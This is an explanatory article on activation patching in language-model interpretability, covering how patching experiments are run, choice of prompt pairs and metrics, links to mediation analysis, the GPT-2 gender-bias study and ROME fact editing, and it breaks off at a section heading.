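# Activation patching as a way to study algorithms in large language models

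## What activation patching is and how an experiment is run

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding out how a neural network arrives at its output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis, though some researchers use one or another of these names only for a particular variant.

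Researchers use activation patching because nobody writes the program that a language model runs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the resulting procedure exists only as arithmetic. However, an experimenter can read every intermediate number and overwrite any of them during a run, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Overwriting is a good way to find the parts that matter, but it is much less obvious that it can reveal an algorithm, the sequence of steps by which the model gets from question to answer.

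### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's internals in the terms that most patching work now uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds something to them. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

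A layer has two parts. Its attention heads work in parallel, and each moves information from some token positions to others. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "in", and only attention heads can move the landmark's identity there from the tokens for "Eiffel Tower".

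After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the components contribute by addition, so the logits are a linear readout of the sum of the components' outputs. An activation is any intermediate vector the model computes, such as the residual stream at one layer and position or the output of one head.

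### One experiment, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard experiment with two landmarks.

1. Choose a clean prompt that produces the behaviour, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt that does not, "The Colosseum is in". The two should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.
2. Run the clean prompt and cache (save) its activations.
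3. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the cached clean one. Everything downstream recomputes from there.
5. Compare the output with that of the two unpatched runs.
6. Repeat for every layer, position or head of interest.

A common way to read the output is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is +3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and +1.0 in the patched run. Researchers usually rescale the result so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

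recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.6

On this pair of prompts, restoring this one activation moves the balance between Paris and Rome 60% of the way back to its clean value. Paris goes from about a seventh as probable as Rome to nearly three times as probable, so the patch changes the answer from Rome to Paris. The 60% figure estimates an indirect effect, which is the part of the landmark's influence on the output that passes through the patched activation.

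Recoveries at different places need not add up to 1, so a recovery of 0.6 doesn't mean that the patched component performs 60% of the computation. Two places that carry the same information can each score 0.6. A late activation also contains the results of whatever earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. In the extreme case, patching the residual stream at the last token after the last layer gives a recovery of exactly 1, because the prediction depends on nothing else. This would hold for any prompt pair in any transformer, so the result is uninformative. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that a module whose activation matters need not be the one whose own weights implement the capability.

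A single patching result gives little information, so experimenters run sweeps, patching many activations in turn. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is a fair example of current practice. It patched three kinds of activation (the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs) across all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 160 prompt pairs and patching in both directions between a short-term and a long-term choice. If token positions are patched one at a time, such a sweep takes 108 patched runs per position for a single pair in one direction, so gradient-based estimates become attractive for larger models. The paper counted an effect as significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, with no correction for having tested many layers. Under that rule, we should expect some isolated layers to appear significant by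 chance alone.

The procedure above patches clean activations into the corrupted run to find which of them suffice to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in the practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising. The reverse, noising, patches corrupted activations into the clean run to find which of the replaced activations the model needs to keep the behaviour. The two methods can give different results for the same component, for instance when the model has backups for it.

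Ablation is a related method that is older and less precise. It needs no second prompt. The experimenter sets an activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation) and checks whether performance drops. But a single activation may carry several pieces of information at once. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it might carry the fact that the text is English, that the sentence states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the activation removes all of these, so a drop in performance could come from losing any one of them.

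### The prompt pair decides the question

Patching avoids that problem by changing only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use variations on one sentence to show how much the results depend on that difference. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian counterpart, "Il Colosseo è dentro", finds where the model represents the language of the prompt. The components that recall the location may work the same way in both runs, in which case the sweep will not find them. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre keeps the language fixed, so the sweep finds where the model processes the landmark and recalls its city. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in ..." keeps the landmark fixed and isolates whatever selects which of its attributes to retrieve.

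So a prompt has no single patching result, because the result also depends on the corrupted prompt paired with it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which applies patching to multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Patching can't reveal whatever the two prompts share. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda consider patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss a component that registers that the answer should be a country, which a complete account of how the model answers would have to include.

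The choice of which word to alter in a sentence can affect which components the experiment finds. Zhang and Nanda tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to particular attention heads, three of which copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", their sweeps missed most of the three. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They attribute the difference to the information each corruption traces, since corrupting the second "John" changes which name is the right answer, while corrupting the opening names changes the names themselves.

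The results of a sweep also apply only to prompts like the ones it used. A head that matters in prompts about landmarks may do something unrelated when the model processes computer code, and patching on the landmark prompts won't reveal it.

### How to corrupt, and what to measure

There are two common ways to make the corrupted prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors for the key words, usually with a spread three times that of the model's token vectors. The other swaps the key words for similar ones, as with the two landmarks. Noise is convenient because it requires no matching second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that answered 49% of them correctly. They restored MLP activations in groups of five neighbouring layers, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around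 layer 16. With swapped words, the peak hardly stood out. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise is the source of the misleading results, based on the sentences about John and Mary. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct one. Swapping words preserved that pattern, with the names exchanged. Noise split the attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names, so it disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring a set of earlier heads that steer the copying then recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this explanation tentative and do not dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model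 with 6 billion parameters, swapping words gave the sharper peaks. They still recommend swaps wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists, and Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer paired prompts.

Even when an experimenter swaps words in the prompt, patching may put the model in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at its right edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at its top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same thing can happen whenever an experimenter patches part of a vector. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unnatural state activates a pathway that is dormant on real inputs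 and happens to produce the predicted output. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions produce unnatural states in real models, but their examples of the damaging kind are synthetic, so it is still unknown how often the problem makes real results misleading.

The experimenter must also choose a metric. Probability is often a poor choice, even though it seems the natural one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a component's apparent importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing. On their factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping words, the ratio of last to middle was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22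 measured by logit difference. The evidence that recall happens mostly at the last subject token is therefore much weaker under logit difference.

Measuring probability can also hide components that push against the right answer. After one of the swaps on the John and Mary sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda's cutoff for detecting a harmful head was a drop of about 0.027. A head known from earlier work to hurt performance scored −0.022 and was missed, though it was detected when they measured logit difference instead.

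Both guides therefore favour the logit difference. It changes in proportion to what components write into the residual stream, and it cancels out anything that raises both answers equally, such as a head that boosts all names. But it can make a patch that breaks the model look partly successful. In the worked example, if such a patch gives "Paris" and "Rome" the same logit, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is (0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.4. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether the one for "Paris" rose.

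Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean run's. It is useful when there is no single wrong answer to compare against, but it penalises any departure from the clean run, including those the experimenter does not care about. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this adds very little computation compared with running the model.

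Finally, Zhang and Nanda compare the peak effect of restoring a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time, using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers interact, so a sharp peak from a wide window should not be credited to the layer at its centre.

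### What it takes to claim an algorithm

"Algorithm" here means the variables a model computes, the operations that link them, and their order. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this idea precise with causal models in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A causal model is a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a function for each that computes its value from the values of other variables. One of their examples has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One variable records whether the first two inputs are equal, another records whether the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if those two variables have the same value.

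The example is useful because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. The output is 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. A program that instead compares input one with three, and two with four, gives the same output on all sixteen possible inputs, and so does a program that counts the ones. Finding out which program a system runs therefore requires looking inside it. Patching is one way to do this, and it can support claims of quite different strength.

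The weakest claim is that a location matters, meaning that changing the activation there changes the output. A good sweep with a sensible metric directly supports this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate the claim's limits with a model refusing a harmful request. If an intervention at some layer alters refusal, the researcher may say that it does so under the tested conditions, but not yet that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will operate on new kinds of prompt.

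A stronger claim is that a particular place in the network holds a particular variable. To test it, the experimenter must predict what each patch will do, including when it should do nothing. In the four-input example, someone might propose that a certain place records whether inputs one and two are equal. If so, running the network on 0000, where the output is 1, and patching that place with its value from 0100 should change the output to 0. The experiment may well confirm this, but the output would also be 0 if the place recorded whether inputs two and four are equal. Patching from 1100 distinguishes the two proposals. Inputs one and two are equal there, so the output should not change if the first proposal is right. Inputs two and four differ, so the output should flip if the second is right.

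Patches judged in this way against a causal model are called interchange interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of them that produce the result the causal model predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats this accuracy as a graded measure of how well the causal model describes the network. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests methods for the two kinds of claim separately, with one track for locating the components behind a behaviour and another for locating variables.

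The strongest claim is that *the model computes the answer by these steps*. It requires finding where the model holds each variable, along with evidence about which variables feed into which and what operation combines them. Evidence about the operation is easy to overlook. In the example, the output is 1 when both records are 1, and changing either record alone to 0 changes the output to 0. These results fit both "the output is 1 if the records agree" and "the output is 1 if both records are 1". Only changing both records to 0 together can distinguish these rules, since the output would be 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

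Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, turned this into a general result. Suppose patching a head shifts the logit difference by 0.5. To learn whether the shift would be the same after an earlier head has changed, one needs the output in four conditions: with neither head replaced, with only the earlier one replaced, with only the later one, and with both. The interaction effect is

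both − earlier only − later only + neither

and it is zero when the two effects simply add. Ordinary sweeps do not supply the numbers. They never replace both heads, and when they replace the earlier head they let the later one recompute, whereas the formula needs it held at its original value.

The gap widens with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues considered rules whose output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' activations, with each component affecting the next linearly. With two components, such a rule has 10 coefficients, and patching one place at a time can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five components, it can determine only 16 out of 56. Real networks don't fit these assumptions exactly. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always had some sensitivity to an interaction of this class, but in 171 of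 the runs the tested interaction produced a signal over ten times larger, in mean square, when the experimenters patched both places together. Most circuit analyses rely on single patches, so this matters a good deal for any claim about an algorithm's steps.

Claims at this level also depend on assumptions that are rarely stated in published papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions behind patching, which are that the targeted components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit of thirty papers also found no such sections,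 but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, where these sections would not appear. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, although Lin and Liu picked those papers by hand.

### Which models count as production-scale

A production-scale model is one that a company deploys to the public, or an open model of comparable size. Anthropic's Claude models qualify, as do the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 small (124 million), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and Alpaca (7 billion) are too small. DeepMind's Chinchilla is a borderline case because it has 70 billion parameters but was never released to the public.

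Much of the standard advice about metrics and corruption comes from Zhang and Nanda's comparisons, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a current open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion, several hundred times as many.

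## Lesions, mediation analysis and the first interventions inside language models

Activation patching draws on three earlier kinds of research. Neuroscientists damage or stimulate parts of a brain to find out what those parts do. Epidemiologists and statisticians use mediation analysis to estimate what share of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. By 2018, a few machine-learning researchers were editing the internal states of networks to see whether the output changed. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought mediation analysis to transformer language models, and most later patching work builds on it.

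### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

In a lesion study, researchers infer what a part does from what goes wrong without it. If damage to one area of the brain leaves a patient unable to speak, that area is plausibly involved in speech. In a stimulation study, they activate the part and observe what happens. Either kind of inference is difficult to check in a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 that engineers understand completely.

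Other engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their wiring, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run commercial video games. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then "lesioned" each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor still drew the game's first frame. They lesioned a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it in place but stuck on. This is arguably as close to stimulation as to damage.

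Of the transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games when stuck, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude from the 186 that the chip has some transistors specifically for Donkey Kong and others specifically for Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that the processor uses for whatever program it is running. Presumably a transistor matters to only one game because that game's opening instructions use some circuit in a way the other two don't. Testing three other games would probably produce a different list of such transistors.

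An engineer would describe the chip's operation as a repeating cycle in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the contents of its registers (small internal stores) to an arithmetic unit and saves the result. The lesion results do not reveal any of this cycle, even though the experimenters had a perfect wiring diagram, no noise, and the ability to interfere with any single part. Other standard analyses did little better. For example, some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but the ones Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting that brightness.

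This is a warning for anyone who expects complete access to a network to be enough to understand it. But some of the trouble came from the design of the experiment, and patching can avoid part of it. Running a game is a broad behaviour that uses much of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled which code the processor was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. A well-chosen prompt pair gives similar control by holding most of the computation fixed and varying one thing. They also say that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Researchers who test a network against a causal model look for a specific structure in this way, although they have to guess what it is.

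### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains mediation analysis with an imaginary trial in which a programme gets smokers to quit. Quitting lowers their risk of a heart attack and also makes them less likely to develop high blood pressure. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the reduction in heart attack risk is due to the effect on blood pressure.

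Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that a trial that randomises only the treatment cannot answer such questions without special assumptions, even if it is a crossover trial, in which each participant receives both treatments. The answer depends on what would happen to a person who quits smoking but has the blood pressure they would have had as a smoker, and no such trial includes a person in that condition.

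With a neural network, the experimenter can create the missing case by taking the input from one run and the intermediate value from another, then combining them in a third. Vig and colleagues point out that a model can process the same sentence under any intervention, whereas a patient who has taken a drug can't also be observed without having taken it. In medicine, estimates of the same quantity rest on assumptions that no randomised experiment can test.

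We can use the numbers from the landmark example in the previous section. Y(input, activation) is the logit difference when the prompt comes from one run and the chosen activation from another. The logit difference was +3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run, and +1.0 in the corrupted run with the clean activation. Suppose it is +2.0 in the clean run with the corrupted activation. These values give the following effects, which researchers in practice average over many prompts.

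| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) | 3.0 − (−2.0) = 5.0 |
| Direct | Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) | 2.0 − (−2.0) = 4.0 |
| Indirect, by denoising | Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) | 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0 |
| Indirect, by noising | Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 |

The total effect can be computed from the two ordinary runs without patching. The direct effect is the part of the landmark's influence that reaches the output without passing through the chosen activation, so measuring it means changing the prompt while holding that activation at its corrupted value. The recovery score of 0.6 in the previous section is the denoising effect divided by the total effect, 3.0 / 5.0.

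The indirect effect through this activation is 60% of the total effect when measured by denoising and 20% when measured by noising, and both calculations are correct. The direct effect and the noising effect always add up to the total, because Y(clean, corrupted) cancels out. The direct effect and the denoising effect add up to 7.0, which is 2.0 more than the total. Other parts of the model also carry the landmark's identity here, so either route alone can produce most of the effect, and the sum counts the shared part twice. The correction of −2.0 is an interaction effect between the activation and everything that bypasses it.

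Interactions can also have the opposite effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then works with it to fight a disease. Neither the drug nor the active protein has any effect on the disease without the other. The direct effect and the indirect effect calculated by the denoising formula are therefore both zero, although the drug works. Under the noising formula, the indirect effect equals the drug's entire benefit.

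Authors give the same name to different rows of the table. Robins and Greenland called the direct effect "pure" and the noising version of the indirect effect "total". Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) renamed the direct effect "natural" and defined the natural indirect effect by the denoising formula. Miles's *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising formula and describes this as common in the field. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for the noising formula when it re-derives what patching estimates. The two definitions differ only in which prompt is the baseline. In a linear model they give the same number, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Transformers are not linear, so a reader has to check the formula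 or the direction of the patch to know which effect a paper means.

Pearl also explains why ablation can't isolate an indirect effect. A drug might cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. An experimenter could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and measure the drug's effect at that dose, which Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. The equivalent in a network is to set an activation to the same constant in both the clean and the corrupted run, then compare the outputs. There is no corresponding controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant never blocks the direct route. To isolate the indirect route, the experimenter must give the intermediate variable the value it would have had under the other treatment.

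Pearl extended the idea from single variables to paths. Suppose X affects Z, both affect W, and Z and W together determine Y. To measure only the effect of changing X along the path X → Z → W → Y, one computes W from the new Z and the old X, then computes Y from the new W and the old Z. The calculation therefore uses two values of Z at once. Path patching in transformers uses the same construction, with attention heads and MLP layers in place of the variables.

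### Editing the state of a network

Well before anyone patched transformers, researchers trained classifiers to read information out of networks' internal states. But these classifiers can detect information that the network doesn't use. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) went a step further in studying how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model was an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state.

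They first trained classifiers to predict from the model's state whether the subject was singular or plural. This showed when and where the model represented number, and where that information became corrupted in sentences the model got wrong. Then they intervened while the model processed difficult sentences. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the intervention as using the classifier's gradients to modify the network's activations. These gradients indicate how to change the state to change the classifier's prediction. The model's accuracy rose considerably.

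That is good evidence that later steps of the computation respond to the information the classifier found. It is weaker evidence about what the network does without intervention, since the classifier determined the edit and the network might never produce such a state by itself. Mueller and colleagues mention similar studies from around the same time that forced individual neurons on or off, first in image generators and then in translation systems.

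In an interchange intervention, researchers replace a value inside a network with the corresponding value from another run of the same network, then check the output against a causal model. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in papers from 2020 and 2021, using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

A causal model of verb agreement might have one intermediate variable, the number of the subject (singular or plural), which determines the verb. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and replaces the state thought to hold that variable with its value from "The dog near the trees". The verb should change from "are" to "is". It should stay "are" if the value comes from "The dogs near the tree" instead.

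Unlike the edits in the 2018 experiment, the first swap counts as a success even though it makes the network's grammar worse, because it is judged by whether the network follows the causal model rather than by how well it performs. The hard part is knowing which state to swap, and later methods use training to search for it.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses between "he" and "she" after a prompt such as "The nurse said that". They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts. Their measure was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. In their worked example, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change:

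total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The indirect effect of a neuron (one entry in the vector at the profession word) comes from a patched run, in which the prompt still contains "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it had for "man". The resulting ratio replaces 13.1 in the same formula. This is Pearl's version of the indirect effect, with the "nurse" prompt as the baseline.

The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.12 in a GPT-2 small with random weights, so the effect comes from training. It is less clear that the number measures bias, because much of what the patches trace is the model's use of "he" for a man, which is usually correct. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1 there. If it still treated "man" the same way, its total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1.

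The effect looked concentrated in GPT-2 small, where patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. Of those neurons, 57% came from the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or the first layer's output. Some concentration in the embeddings is inevitable, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word and so must reproduce the total effect. The embedding is one of 13 sets of neurons in GPT-2 small, so just under 8% of the neurons were already guaranteed to be enough. Needing only about half that share is interesting, but much less striking than the 4% figure on its own. The peak at the embeddings also did not appear in the same form in the five models outside the GPT-2 family that Vig and colleagues tested.

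They also concluded that neurons work synergistically, because the individual effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, while all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The choice of measure could explain much of this gap. The logarithm of a ratio of probabilities is a logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. For example, if ten neurons each raised the logit difference by 0.45 without interacting, each one alone would have an effect of e^0.45 − 1, or about 0.57. These individual effects would add up to 5.7, but the ten neurons together would have an effect of e^4.5 − 1, or about 89.

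To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts that mention two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", which fits the nurse, and the other is "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" should favour the farmer's continuation. The patch replaced a head's attention weights, which determine how much the final pronoun attends to each earlier word, with the weights from the "he" prompt. It did not change the information the head moves from those words.

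These effects were far smaller. The average total effect on the main set of sentences was 0.25 in GPT-2 small, so the change of pronoun raised the ratio by a quarter. That average covers the 87 of 160 sentences left after Vig and colleagues dropped those with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. On all 160, the average was 0.115. The head results therefore come from sentences on which the model shows the expected bias, which is reasonable for locating a mechanism but gives little indication of how common the bias is.

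The experimenters added heads one at a time, always choosing the one that increased the effect most, and needed only 10 of the model's 144 heads to match the effect of patching all of them. The first six were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the ten match a net total in which some heads cancel others out. Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, showed a similar concentration. In BERT, which fills in missing words, the result depended on how the experimenters scored the continuations.

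Unlike the neurons, the heads seemed to act independently. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of their separate effects came within about 11% of their joint effect. The two are close partly because the effects are small. Small changes in a ratio are nearly proportional to the changes in its logarithm, so the multiplication that inflates the neurons' joint effect hardly matters.

To split the total effect neatly into direct and indirect parts, Vig and colleagues also had to assume that a head's effect is the same whether the prompt says "she" or "he". In the terms of the table above, this means that noising and denoising agree, which is a separate assumption from independence between heads. They checked it for every head and sentence and found that it held roughly, with a slope of 1.04 between the two sides and an R² of 0.78. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the agreement to the prompts,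 since swapping one pronoun changes the activations very little. The direction of patching still mattered, though. When they ranked GPT-2 small's heads on a gender-bias task by noising and by denoising, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.60.

Vig and colleagues came closest to describing an algorithm when they looked at what the most influential heads attend to. On one example in GPT-2 small, a head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, another attended to the words just after that person, and a head in layer 4 attended to the other person. These patterns suggest that a causal model of the behaviour might have two steps, working out whom the pronoun refers to and then continuing with something that such a person would do. The patches support a claim about which heads matter on these sentences, but Vig and colleagues did not test whether any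 head's output holds the identity of that person, or whether later components use it to choose the continuation.

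## Facts about the world in GPT-2 XL

Two years after the gender-bias study, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied mediation analysis to factual knowledge in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They asked where GPT-2 XL stores the fact that lets it complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They called their version of patching causal tracing. From the results they inferred an algorithm for recalling facts, and they then edited the model's weights to test it. Later work supports parts of that algorithm, but gives much less support to the idea that each fact is stored in a specific location that tracing can find.

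### Adding noise and restoring one state

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, giving the right token an average probability of 27.0%. They then added random noise of the usual strength to the vectors of the subject's tokens, such as those of "The Space Needle". Over ten noise samples per statement, the average probability fell to about 8.5%. They reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

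Next they ran the noised prompt again, but restored the residual stream at one layer and one token to its clean value. The resulting rise in the correct token's probability is the indirect effect of that state, measured by denoising. Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map with two peaks. One, as expected, was in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. The other, which nobody had reported before, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the "le" of "Needle".

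The second peak was highest around layer 15 of 48. The paper's main text gives an average indirect effect of 8.7 points there, but an appendix gives an average probability of 15.0%, which would be an increase of 6.5 points. Restoring this one vector therefore recovered between 35% and 47% of the total effect. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each statement, the average probability rose to 19.5%, an increase of 11 points, so the best layer varied from fact to fact. The important token was not always the last one in the subject; for the maker of "Windows Media Player", the effect came from "Windows".

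They also tested which kind of component was responsible. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Both the noise and the wide windows may exaggerate the MLP peak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring several layers together may also stop corrupted information from flowing between them.

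The best evidence for the MLPs' role came from a variation on the experiment in which Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. So the answer depends on something the middle MLPs compute from the clean early state.

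### The inferred algorithm and the edit built on it

Meng and colleagues proposed that recall works as follows:

1. At the subject's last token, the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject.
2. Each of these layers adds properties of the subject that the model memorised in training, and the additions accumulate in the residual stream.
3. Attention in the high layers copies the accumulated information to the last token of the prompt.

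They also conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, so that any one of them could store any fact.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) tests this by altering one weight matrix in one MLP layer to change a fact. An MLP turns its input into a long hidden vector k, then multiplies k by a matrix W to produce its output. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the key k represents the subject and the value Wk holds information about it. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the Space Needle and a new value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris".

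The key is the average hidden vector at the subject's last token when different random texts come before it. The value comes from an optimisation, which searches for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely without much changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys commonly occur. Including it keeps the change to other stored values as small as possible. If C were the identity matrix, any key at right angles to k\* would return the same value as before.

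Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one every time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded every time on the original prompt, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits worked in one direction only, so changing the Space Needle's location did not change how the model completed "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

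"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak in the causal tracing results. The paper presents these results as evidence that its account of where and how the model stores facts is correct.

### Does tracing predict where edits will work?

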